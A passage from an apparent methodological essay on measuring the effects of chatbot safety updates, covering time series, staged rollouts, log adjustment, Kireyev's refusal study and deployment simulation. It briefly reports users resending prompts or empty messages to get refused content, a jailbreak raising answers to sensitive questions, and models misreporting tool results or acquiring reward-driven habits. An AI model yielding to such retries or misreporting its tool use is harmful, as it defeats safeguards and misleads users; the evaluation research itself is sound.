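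Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. If the share of responses using this personality had grown from 2.5% to 5%, the overall rate would have risen by 66% without any change to the model. OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March, and the number of goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. At a 2.5% share, removing the personality would cut the overall rate by about two thirds if its users then received ordinary responses.

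The next model, GPT-5.5, never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. If the new model doubled the rate in ordinary responses, a comparison of all GPT-5.4 traffic from early March with all GPT-5.5 traffic would still show a 32% fall, because the absence of the personality would lower the overall rate by more than the doubling raised it.

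Adjusting for the setting would fix that comparison, but it would not reveal where the habit came from. During training, OpenAI had rewarded responses that suited the Nerdy personality, and in 76% of the datasets it audited, this reward gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". As the habit grew in training with the Nerdy prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The setting therefore affected the overall rate through both the people who selected it and what the model learned, and an analyst who treated it only as part of the traffic mix would miss the second effect.

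### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series, the design behind the study of Italy's smoking ban, can remove gradual drift. Its usual equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Aₜ + β₃Aₜ(t − T) + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the undesired-response rate in week t, T is the first week after the launch, and Aₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the weekly trend before the launch. β₂ is the jump at the launch, β₃ is the change in the weekly trend, and εₜ is noise. The estimated effect in any later week is β₂ + β₃(t − T).

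Suppose the rate is falling by 0.03 points a week and averages 1.87% over the eight weeks before an intervention launches. Without the intervention, it would have averaged 1.63% over the next eight weeks. The intervention lowers it by a further 0.15 points, to 1.48%. A plain before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 0.39 points, or 21%, while the time series gives 0.15 points, or 9%.

The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the launch. If a second launch happens in the same week, β₂ includes the effects of both.

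A news story can cause errors in either direction. If reports about chatbots and suicide bring in more distressed users just after the launch, the intervention looks less effective than it is. If the reports come shortly before the launch, the rate climbs in the last few weeks of the earlier period, and an analyst who projects that climb forward overestimates the intervention's effect. The second error is a particular risk because developers often introduce safeguards in response to bad publicity.

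Users who leave can also distort the comparison. Some people who are strongly attached to a chatbot may leave as soon as it becomes more reserved. The rate then falls on the launch date even if the new model handles the remaining conversations no better. That fall is part of the total effect but not of the effect on a fixed mix of traffic.

Frequent updates also leave little time to estimate a trend. Only seven weeks separated the August and October versions of GPT-5, and the routing test had begun by the seventh week. With seven weekly measurements, the standard error of the projected trend four weeks after the launch is about 1.4 times the ordinary week-to-week noise. With 26 measurements, it would be about half the noise. Rates in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, which makes the real uncertainty larger than these figures.

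### An unaffected comparison series

If an evaluator has a comparison series, subtracting its changes can remove the effects of outside events such as news or the school calendar. This assumes that the comparison series responds to the same events but not to the intervention.

Retraining a model makes it hard to find a comparison series that the update didn't affect. The October 2025 update was about mental health, but OpenAI's test scores improved in 12 of 13 categories, including hate, harassment and sexual content. The rate of factual errors on an unrelated quiz also changed slightly, from 49% to 52%. Subtracting the change in another type of failure, such as hateful responses, would therefore have removed part of the update's own effect.

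People who had chosen an older model would in principle be a better comparison group, since the update did not retrain their model. But the routing system also made this comparison unreliable, because it moved sensitive messages away from models such as GPT-4o and so removed the conversations the evaluator needed from the comparison group.

Another change launched at the same time as the update distorts a comparison between the updated and older models less than it distorts a single series, provided that it reaches both groups of users and affects them equally. The effect of new crisis hotlines, for example, cancels out if the developer adds them for everyone, but not if it adds them only in the updated model's interface. The effect of news may not cancel out if the groups use the chatbot differently, since news may affect people who confide in a chatbot more than those who use it for programming.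 If dissatisfied users switch from the updated model to the older one, both series change, and the difference between them partly reflects that switching.

### Staged rollouts and difference-in-differences

A developer can create a comparison group by releasing an update to some users first. The standard analysis, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among users who have not yet received the update from the change among those who have:

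effect = (updated group after − updated group before) − (waiting group after − waiting group before)

The groups can start with different rates, as long as their rates would have changed by the same amount without the update. This assumption is called parallel trends. An analyst can check whether the trends were parallel before the rollout. Finding that they were makes the assumption more believable but does not prove that it holds in the weeks afterward.

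Comparing an updated group with one still waiting for the update assumes that, without the update, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount, either in percentage points or in proportion. Suppose the updated group's rate falls from 2.0% to 1.2% while the waiting group's falls from 1.0% to 0.8%. In percentage points, the estimated effect is −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6. In proportion, the waiting group's rate fell by a fifth, which would have taken the updated group to 1.6%, so the estimated effect is −0.4 points. When the groups start from different rates, evaluators should choose the scale before they see the results.

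When an update is rolled out in stages, comparing new recipients with earlier ones can give a misleading estimate. Suppose the update lowers the rate by 0.2 points in its first week and by 0.5 points from the second week on, as users get used to it. Country A receives it in week 1 and country B in week 2. In week 2 the rate falls by 0.2 points in B and by another 0.3 points in A. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B gets −0.2 − (−0.3) = +0.1, and would wrongly conclude that the update raised the rate. Comparing each new group only with users who have not yet received the update avoids this mistake.

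Launching another feature in only one of the countries breaks the parallel-trends assumption, as does a local news event. Releasing the update to randomly chosen accounts within each country largely solves both problems. Randomization should be by account rather than by conversation, especially now that safety summaries let one conversation influence the next.

People can still leave after being randomly assigned to a model. Suppose each group has 100 people who each send 20 sensitive messages a week, and 10% of the responses are undesired, which makes 200 undesired responses per group. The new model is no better, but half of the people assigned to it dislike it and leave. Their group's rate per sensitive message stays at 10%, while its number of undesired responses falls to 100 a week. The evaluator should report both the rate and the number, and should count the number over all accounts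 originally assigned to the group, including inactive ones. If the people who left were those with the hardest conversations, the rate would fall as well, and it would no longer describe the old mix of traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes early results from A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different users over the same period. GPT-5.1 Thinking encouraged emotional reliance less often than its predecessor, with high statistical confidence. Most other differences in the mental-health, self-harm and emotional-reliance domains were uncertain, and OpenAI warns that the error bars are wide because the failures are rare and the tests fairly small.

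The same model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's difficult test conversations about emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Instant's mental-health results also differed, improving slightly among users but declining slightly on the test set. OpenAI explains that the test conversations are close to a worst case, since they are typically long and already contain bad responses from earlier models. A model can plausibly get worse at recovering from such conversations while getting better at avoiding them.

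Detecting a modest improvement in a rare failure takes a very large experiment. If the self-harm rate is 5 per 100,000, an experiment would need about seven million graded responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall. OpenAI says it continues these measurements after launch to make them more precise, but it does not mention keeping a control group. Once every user has the new model, more data make the new rate more precise, but comparing it with the old rate is again a before-and-after comparison.

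## Adjusting conversation logs for prompts, users and settings

A developer without a randomly assigned control group can still adjust its existing logs by comparing conversations with similar prompts, users and settings. The prompt usually matters most because the model responds to it directly. An analyst has to convert the prompt's text into numbers before using it in a regression.

### Turning a prompt into a covariate

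The simplest approach is to label each prompt with a topic and compare medical prompts only with other medical prompts. Anyone can check such labels, but they group a question about a safe dose with a question about a lethal dose. A risk score from a moderation tool can separate those two questions, but it ignores subject matter. In Kireyev's data, "Write a python code to destroy world" had almost the same risk score as an exam question about the facial nerve, about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

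An embedding keeps more of a text's meaning. It is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a language model computes from the text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An analyst can use these numbers in a regression or to find near-duplicate prompts. Near-duplicates allow the closest comparison, but most prompts don't have one. Kireyev had 537 refused prompts for Vicuna-13b, an open model, but his strictest matching rule produced only 61 pairs.

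Political scientists faced this problem when they studied censorship on Chinese social media. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen compare users whose posts were censored with users whose similar posts the censors missed. They summarise each post by its mix of topics and by how strongly its words predict censorship. Matching on topics alone could pair a post about a protest march with one about a holiday parade. Matching only on the predicted probability of censorship could pair a post about protests with a pornographic one, because censors are equally likely to remove either. For this reason, they don't find the approach of Belloni and colleagues useful for matching texts.

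The text summary used by Roberts and colleagues discards word order and punctuation, so the analyst has to judge whether either matters. They recommend reading matched pairs side by side, which is impossible with most other kinds of data. A developer could read 100 matched pairs, each with one prompt from before a launch and one from after. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) presents a statistical model that predicts how well people would say two documents match, so an analyst can compare matching methods without asking people to read every pair.

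Roberts and colleagues also warn against adjusting for text that the treatment influenced, or for words that predict the treatment but have no other link to the outcome. In a launch study, adjusting for names from that week's news would magnify any remaining bias, as adjusting for the make of phone did in the earlier example.

### Embeddings trained for the comparison

An analyst can also train the embedding specifically for the comparison. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, prove that if the full text is enough to remove confounding, so is any summary that keeps the information relevant to both treatment and outcome. They retrained BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict the treatment, the outcome and randomly hidden words at the same time.

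They tested the method on real texts with simulated outcomes so that they would know the true effect. The table compares several summaries of the text, all used with the same simple estimator.

| Summary of the text | Reddit comments (true effect 1.00) | Research papers (true effect 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no adjustment) | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| Word counts | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| Standard topic model | 1.20 | 0.07 |
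| BERT embedding, not retrained | −15.0 | −0.25 |
| BERT embedding, retrained | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The standard BERT embedding did far worse than no adjustment, so a general-purpose embedding is not always a safe choice. The retrained version did best on Reddit, but an ordinary topic model matched it on the papers. A developer could run the same kind of test on its own prompts by simulating outcomes with a known effect and checking which summary recovers that effect.

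In real data, adjustment can reverse the conclusion. Papers with a fashionable word such as "neural" in the title were accepted more often than other papers, by 8 percentage points. After adjustment for the abstract, their acceptance rate was 2 or 3 points lower than that of other papers.

### When the text is not enough

Veitch and colleagues assume that the text contains all the confounding, and they say that nobody can check this from the data. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, give the error that results when the assumption fails. Let X stand for everything relevant about a user, including what the prompt leaves out. Let μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) be the expected outcomes with and without the intervention. Among conversations with the same prompt text p,

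bias(p) = { E[μ₁(X) | A = 1, p] − E[μ₁(X) | p] } − { E[μ₀(X) | A = 0, p] − E[μ₀(X) | p] }

Suppose many people open a conversation with "I can't sleep". Before a launch, 10% of them are in crisis, and afterwards 20% are. At some point in the conversation, the model gives an undesired response to 20% of the people in crisis and 2% of the others, and the launch changes neither rate. The overall rate for this prompt still rises from 3.8% to 5.6%, so comparing identical prompts before and after the launch gives a bias of 1.8 percentage points.

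Unmeasured user intent is a smaller problem when the outcome is the model's first response than when it is a later one. The first response depends only on the model's input and settings, so two users with the same input and settings are equally likely to get a bad answer, whatever their intentions. Intent can therefore bias a comparison of first responses only through parts of the input that the covariates miss, such as a stored memory of earlier chats or a phrase whose meaning the embedding doesn't fully capture. Later responses also depend on the user's follow-up messages, which can reflect intentions that the opening prompt didn't reveal. An evaluator who adjusts logs should probably start with first responses, although these don't show harms that build up over a long conversation.

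In simulations where the text captured only part of the confounding, Veitch and colleagues' adjusted estimates became less accurate as the text captured less of it, but they were always more accurate than the unadjusted estimate.

### Refusals as a natural experiment

Kireyev documents every step of such an adjustment on real chat logs, in a study of whether users leave after a model refuses a request. The study does not evaluate a safety intervention, but someone evaluating one would face most of the same problems.

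A language model picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it may refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. Kireyev uses this randomness as a natural experiment. When several people send the same prompt and only some are refused, the refusals are random, so any systematic difference in what the two groups do next is an effect of the refusal.

The treatment is a refusal in the first response, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. The covariates are the 1,024 numbers in the prompt's embedding and one risk score. Kireyev kept only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, because refusals occur mainly there. He estimates the average effect of refusal among the conversations that the model refused.

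He estimated it in four ways:

- matching each refused prompt with an answered one whose risk score was within 0.1
- matching on both the risk score and the embedding, so that the two prompts were near-duplicates
- a doubly robust estimator with cross-fitting, which uses every conversation
- the same estimator without conversations whose predicted probability of refusal was below 10% or above 90%

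The main results come from the doubly robust estimator with all conversations. One machine-learning model predicts m̂₀, the probability that a user would continue after an answer, and another predicts ê, the probability of a refusal. If the model refused n conversations, then

effect = (1/n) × { Σ(refused) (Y − m̂₀) − Σ(answered) [ê / (1 − ê)] × (Y − m̂₀) }

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second sum corrects errors in m̂₀ and gives the most weight to answered prompts that the model usually refuses. The weight is 9 for an answered prompt with a 90% chance of refusal and about 0.1 for one with a 10% chance. Kireyev caps ê at 98%, which limits the weight to 49. He uses these weights in his worked example, but the formula in his methods section estimates the average effect over all conversations.

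The worked example uses the repeated request for a story about a hypnotised cousin. One user left after a refusal. The predicted chance of continuing was 29.3%, so this conversation adds −0.293 to the first sum. The user in the only conversation with an answer also left. That conversation had a weight of 0.988 and a 37.1% predicted chance of continuing, so subtracting its weighted error adds 0.367 to the total.

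The argument from chance is strong for exact duplicates, but most conversations in the main estimate have no duplicate. In the largest sample, from the GPT-4-Turbo snapshot, the covariates predict refusals well. A randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher predicted probability of refusal than a randomly chosen answered prompt 90% of the time. Much of the variation in refusals therefore comes from the content of prompts rather than chance, so the estimate depends on how well the embedding captures that content. Nearly word-for-word pairs gave an effect of −11.7 points, reassuringly close to the main estimate of −13.4.

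In a before-and-after comparison, the launch date rather than chance determines which system answers, so there is no natural experiment, although methods for adjusting for prompts still apply. Kireyev could add the date as a covariate because refusals and answers occurred in the same weeks. Doing so changed the estimates in his three largest samples by at most 0.13 points, despite the drift in refusal rates. When a new system launches to everyone at once, the two systems' answers don't overlap in time, so the date can't be adjusted for in this way.

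### Results before and after adjustment

The study covers 15 models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a public demonstration site. Four models appear in two samples each, giving 19 model-sample combinations, of which 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal significantly reduced the chance that the user continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The table gives some of the doubly robust estimates.

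| Model and sample | Refusals | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 884 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 540 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, risk-enriched sample | 1,952 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Koala-13b | 898 | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risk-enriched sample | 2,613 | +8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat (excluded) | 1,608 | −24.5 | −36.1 to −12.9 |

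Users of Koala-13b, an open chat model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjustment reduced the difference to about 3 points. Most of the prompts Koala refused were risky, and the people who wrote them tended to leave regardless of the response. The raw difference therefore overstated the effect of refusals about sevenfold.

Kireyev interprets the two GPT-4o results as evidence that the same model can have different effects on different users. That may be true, but the results don't establish it, because the 4.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.2 points if the two samples are independent. The samples are also more alike than their names suggest. Both estimates use only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, and the median scores are 0.18 and 0.14.

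Kireyev excluded Llama-2-13b-chat because it refused 68% of its risky prompts. Nearly half of those prompts had a predicted refusal probability above 90%, so there were few comparable answers, and each received a large weight. Without the extreme cases, the estimate shrank from −24.5 to −18.0 points. The models with the strictest safeguards can therefore be the hardest to study from logs. A new filter that blocks every prompt of a certain kind would present the same problem to an analyst studying how users react to it.

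### Rosenbaum's measure of hidden confounding

Kireyev uses Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) to measure how much an unrecorded confounder could matter. The method assumes that when two conversations match on every covariate, unrecorded differences make the odds of a refusal at most Γ times as high in one as in the other. If Γ is 1, chance alone decides which one the model refuses. The analyst raises Γ step by step, repeats the significance test under the least favourable assumptions, and reports the value at which the result stops being significant.

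Suppose there are 200 matched pairs in which one user continued and the other left, and in 140 of them the user who left had received the refusal. If refusals had no effect and there were no hidden confounding, we would expect about 100 such pairs. If a hidden difference could raise one user's odds of refusal by a factor of up to Γ, the probability that the user who left is the refused one could be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ). At Γ = 1.5 this is 60%, or 120 expected pairs, so 140 would still be surprising. At Γ = 1.8 it is 64%, or about 129 expected pairs, and 140 is roughly at the threshold of significance for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The result therefore remains significant for values of Γ up to about 1.8.

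For a launch, Γ describes how much more likely one of two matching prompts was to arrive after the launch date. If an unlabelled kind of prompt grew from 5% to 13.6% of its category, its odds of arriving after the launch would be three times those of the other prompts, so Γ would be 3. Unlike the robustness value, Γ limits only the confounder's link with the treatment, and the test allows for a link of any strength with the outcome.

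Kireyev regards a Γ of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 main combinations reach it in at least one matching design. But two of those six have doubly robust estimates indistinguishable from zero. For GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, matching on the risk score gave an effect of −13.1 points with a Γ of 4.9, while the doubly robust estimate was −1.0. For Koala-13b, matching gave −16.0 points with a Γ of 3.1, while the doubly robust estimate was −3.1. Risk-score matching can pair a request to destroy the world with a question about the facial nerve, so it probably left large differences in content that adjusting for the embedding would have removed. A high Γ is therefore weak evidence of a real effect when the matching ignored covariates that the analyst had.

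The four estimators mostly agree. The median gap between the main estimate and the near-duplicate matching estimate is 1.2 points, and the two have the same sign in all 13 cases. This agreement makes a mistake in any one statistical model less likely. All four methods assume there is no unrecorded confounding, so their agreement is not evidence against it.

Suppose, for example, that half of the prompts in every group contain a trick phrase that the embedding doesn't capture. The model refuses 40% of the prompts with the phrase and 10% of the others. Users who know the trick are persistent, so 60% of them continue, compared with 30% of other users, whether or not the model refuses. Then 80% of refused prompts contain the phrase, but only 40% of answered ones do. As a result, 54% of users continue after a refusal and 42% after an answer. All four methods would give an estimate of about +12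 points, and their agreement would make the false result look reliable.

### Repeated and persistent users

One person's conversations resemble each other, so 100 conversations from one user contain less information than 100 from different users. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating users, rather than individual conversations, as independent. They leave the estimate unchanged and usually widen its confidence interval.

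For GPT-3.5 Turbo, clustering by user made the standard error 6.55 times as large. The interval had been 6.0 to 10.3 points, apparently a clear positive effect, and it widened to −5.9 to 22.2, which includes zero. The 29,936 conversations gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The sample had 10,130 users, with about three conversations each on average. If all had been equally active, clustering could have increased the standard error by a factor of at most 1.7, so a few extremely active users must have had a large influence on the estimate. Across the 13 main combinations, treating conversations as independent would have produced ten significant results instead of seven.

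Kireyev identified users by their IP address, which is imperfect because several people may share an address and one person may have several. The LMSYS data contain no user identifier, so for those models he could only group near-duplicate prompts.

The positive GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate seems to come from people who didn't accept the refusal. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 78% repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. Empty messages made up 41% of all follow-ups. Sending an empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check the second response often contained what the first had refused. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

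Retries also affect safety evaluations. Suppose 100 people each send one dangerous request, and the model complies with 10 of the requests. After an update, it complies with 4% of requests, but each person now tries three times. The rate of dangerous answers per request has fallen by 60%, but if the attempts are independent, the share of people who obtain at least one has risen from 10% to about 11.5% (1 − 0.96³). An evaluator should report the share of users who obtain a dangerous answer as well as the rate per response.

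Comparing each user's conversations with that same user's other conversations removes stable differences between people, such as their profession or general caution. It does not remove changes within a person, such as retrying a prompt. In Kireyev's three largest samples, 77% to 84% of the near-duplicate pairs came from a single address, often because someone had resubmitted a prompt. If that person starts a new conversation after a refusal, the first one appears abandoned in the data, although the person is still using the chatbot. For the GPT-4-Turbo snapshot, matching across users changed the estimate from −11.9 to −27.6 points. The matched prompts were less similar, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much the estimate can depend on which users the analyst compares.

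A comparison of the same users before and after an update includes only people who used the chatbot in both periods, so it excludes anyone who quit because of the update.

### Settings that the log does not record

Even an exact copy of the prompt leaves out settings that affect the response, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. People on the LMSYS site could change the temperature with a slider, but the published data don't include the values they chose. If enthusiasts raised the temperature, therefore received fewer refusals, and also tended to stay longer, the data would overstate how much refusals made people leave sooner. This problem hardly arises in WildChat, where the temperature was almost constant.

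A model can also change while its name stays the same. The conversations labelled Vicuna-13b come from several versions, and nobody documented when the site switched between them. A log from a company's own product should have fewer such gaps, but the company's engineers still have to store the settings with each response.

The system prompt is probably the most important of these settings for a safety evaluation. Suppose two businesses use the same model, and only one instructs it to refuse medical questions. If that business doubles its traffic after a launch, the rate of inappropriate medical advice across the whole log falls even if the new model behaves the same as the old one, and adjusting for the user's words does not correct the error. Recording a version number for each system prompt would let the analyst separate the two businesses. But if the developer rewrote its own system prompt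 as part of the update, the prompt version changes at the same time as the model, and the analyst can't separate their effects.

Logs may also exclude users who don't allow the company to use their data. Suppose mental-health conversations are 5% of traffic, and 60% of the people who have them permit data use, compared with 80% of other users. After a news story about leaked chats, only 30% of the people who have mental-health conversations permit it. These conversations then drop from 3.8% of the log to 1.9%, although real traffic hasn't changed. If the undesired-response rate is 10% for these conversations and 1% for the rest, the overall rate measured from the log falls by about an eighth. Adjusting for topic would correct this, unless the people with the most serious problems are the most likely to withdraw permission.

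People who agree to share their conversations may not be typical users. Kireyev warns that the users of both research sites tend to be enthusiasts and testers, and he cautions against applying his figures to consumer products.

### Grading errors that differ between periods

Kireyev's main grader and a second one, WildGuard, agreed on 89% of first responses. When he repeated the analysis with WildGuard's labels alone, the effect for Vicuna-13b shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points and was no longer significant. The other six significant results remained significant. For GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, WildGuard classed 82% of the main grader's refusals as answers, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini often declines part of a request and helps with the rest.

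He also calculated how many wrong labels it would take to reverse each result. For one GPT-4-Turbo snapshot, a simple formula put the threshold at 31.5% of the supposed refusals. When he changed labels in the data and reran the whole analysis, 17.6% was enough, so the formula alone would have overstated how robust the result was. The lower figure is still about four times the share on which the graders disagreed.

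In Kireyev's study the grader labels the treatment, while in a safety evaluation it labels the outcome. Let r be the true undesired-response rate, s the share of undesired responses that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

When failures are rare, false alarms can make up much of the measured failure rate. Suppose that in both periods the true failure rate is 1% and the grader catches 90% of failures. It wrongly flags 1% of the old model's acceptable responses but only 0.5% of the new model's, because the new model writes in a plainer style. The measured rate falls from 1.89% to about 1.40%, an apparent improvement of 26%, even though the true rate has not changed. Using the same grader in both periods does not prevent this error.

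The evaluator can correct the error by estimating s and f separately for each period. People would grade a random sample of responses without knowing which period they came from, including responses that the automatic grader had accepted. The corrected rate is

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the earlier period in the example, this gives (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1%, which is the true rate. The evaluator would need about 4,700 acceptable responses from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false alarms from 1% to 0.5%.

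Some developers use ratings from users instead of a grader, and these ratings can vary with the day of the week. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) found that on an online forum for academics, answers posted on Mondays received higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions showed the same pattern, and scores rose and fell with the number of views, so the difference was probably due to site traffic rather than answer quality.

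### Comparing users of the same version

Users may benefit to different degrees from an update they all receive on the same day, because it can improve a model more at some tasks than at others. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a study from Google, bases an estimator on these differences. The study estimates effects on how much people use the product, but the same idea could apply to safety.

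The analyst first measures how each user divides their time between tasks before the update, and keeps those shares fixed afterwards. If w is a user's share of a task and q is the model's quality rating for it, the user's exposure to quality is

exposure = Σ(tasks) w × q

The analyst subtracts the average exposure under each version and relates what remains to the outcome. A separate term for each version accounts for anything that affected all users at the launch, such as an advertising campaign. Fixing the share of each task in advance prevents a different error, since people may move towards tasks that the new model does better.

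Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 synthetic users over 26 weeks and three versions, with a true effect of 1.0. The estimates recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect. They recovered 63% without the version terms and 62% with shares that changed over time. Most of the shortfall comes from noise in the measured shares. Dividing the estimated effect by the shares' estimated reliability, 0.861, gave 1.017, but the same correction worsened the results for two other outcomes. For session length, the estimate went from 99% of the true effect to 115%.

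The test shows that the calculation works when its assumptions are true, but not whether they are true of real users, because Tribbia wrote the program that generated the data. The main assumption is that users with different tasks but the same recorded characteristics would have behaved alike if the model had served them equally well. But programmers may use a chatbot on more days than novelists do, even when it serves both equally well.

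This assumption is particularly important with the synthetic ratings. Tribbia gives figures for two categories, and their gains were nearly equal, with coding rising from 3.50 to 4.41 and creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. A user who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on writing starts with an exposure 0.43 higher than someone with the opposite habits, and ends with one 0.38 higher. The estimator therefore relies largely on a permanent gap between the two kinds of user and much less on uneven improvement. A version that removed all permanent differences between users recovered 69% of the effect, and Tribbia attributes the shortfall to that version's simpler equation. With real users, that version would be more credible because it compares how much each group changed.

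A developer could compare users who are more and less exposed to a new safeguard. Suppose a filter affects only health questions. The undesired-response rate falls from 1.5% to 0.8% among people who devote 60% of their use to health, and from 0.9% to 0.7% among those who devote 10%. The first group's rate falls by 0.5 points more, and its exposure is 50 percentage points higher, which implies that the filter would lower the rate by 1 point for someone who asked only about health. That effect accounts for 0.6 points of the first group's fall and 0.1 points of the second's. The remaining 0.1 points in each group could come from the season, other product changes, or an improvement that reached every user equally, and this method cannot separate these causes. The estimate would also be wrong if a health scare that week had changed the first group's questions more than the second's.

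## Replaying the same prompts through the old and new models

In a replay, an evaluator runs the same stored prompts through the old and new models and applies the same grader to both sets of responses. The prompts are therefore identical for the two models, even in ways that no label or embedding captures. Adjusting logs, by contrast, corrects for differences in prompts only to the extent that the covariates capture them.

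The difference between the two rates is the fixed-mix effect for the prompts the evaluator stored, so a poor choice of prompts can make the result misleading even though the comparison is fair.

### The 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 versions

An early comparison of this kind was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The researchers chose the questions themselves and sent the same ones to pinned snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from March and June 2023. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. On the 500 primes and 500 composite numbers in the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

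The first version of the paper had tested the models only on primes, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". The test with only primes therefore showed a large drop in accuracy, while a test with only composites would have shown a large improvement. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability, since both versions usually skipped the divisions they claimed to check.

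The revised data support Narayanan and Kapoor on the June version. The paper's breakdown of answers implies that this version got about 2% of the primes right and nearly all of the composites. The March version's 84% accuracy is harder to interpret. It is well above guessing, but about 95% of composite numbers in the tested range have a prime factor below 30, and more than half are even, so a model can recognise many of them as composite without fully checking whether they are prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with such small factors for this reason.

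The choice of grader mattered as much in a programming task. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing site rejected. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%.

The result most relevant to a safety evaluator comes from 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, a relative fall of 76%. When Chen and colleagues added a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), the share answered fell from 78% to 31%, a relative fall of 60%. No change in traffic can explain either fall. But neither figure estimates how much the rate of direct answers fell in ChatGPT's production traffic, which contained a different mix of questions.

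### How deployment simulation works

A replay that is meant to describe production needs prompts from production. Williams and colleagues call their version of this method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
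3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Freeze a grading prompt for each tracked kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's production traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers tested the method on the deployments from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven cover harmful content or unsafe handling of vulnerable users, and nine cover behaviour such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last response in each conversation.

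The fifth step makes the method unusually easy to check, because a forecast can turn out wrong. However, only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, since the tests on earlier models were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved its simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

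### Where the forecasts succeeded and failed

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test sets of difficult prompts. The two can be compared on nine categories in each of three releases, or 27 cases.

| Change in the production rate | Replay right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times, up or down | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
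| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replay did much better than the difficult prompts on large changes and no better on small ones. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were ties, because no model produced extremist content on that test set. Without those three cases, replay scores 9 of 10 on large changes and the difficult prompts score 7 of 10. Counting ties as failures is reasonable, since a test set that never elicits a behaviour can't show a change in it, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how often the difficult prompts give the wrong direction.

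Replay failed to predict only one large change, which was in the rate of disallowed sexual content. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but in production it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses.

The forecasts of exact rates were fairly good overall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 would typically be about 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, the much simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level did about as well. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and a test of whether it was better on average found no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66).

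Replay predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but less accurately in 6 of the 9 that changed less. Splitting the categories this way favors replay, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least that factor in the first group. Nobody knows before a release which categories will be in that group.

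The test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count. If p is the forecast rate and K of N responses misbehaved, the score is

−[ K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p) ] / N

and lower is better. Common behaviours have more influence on this score than rare ones, so a few categories largely decided the result. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
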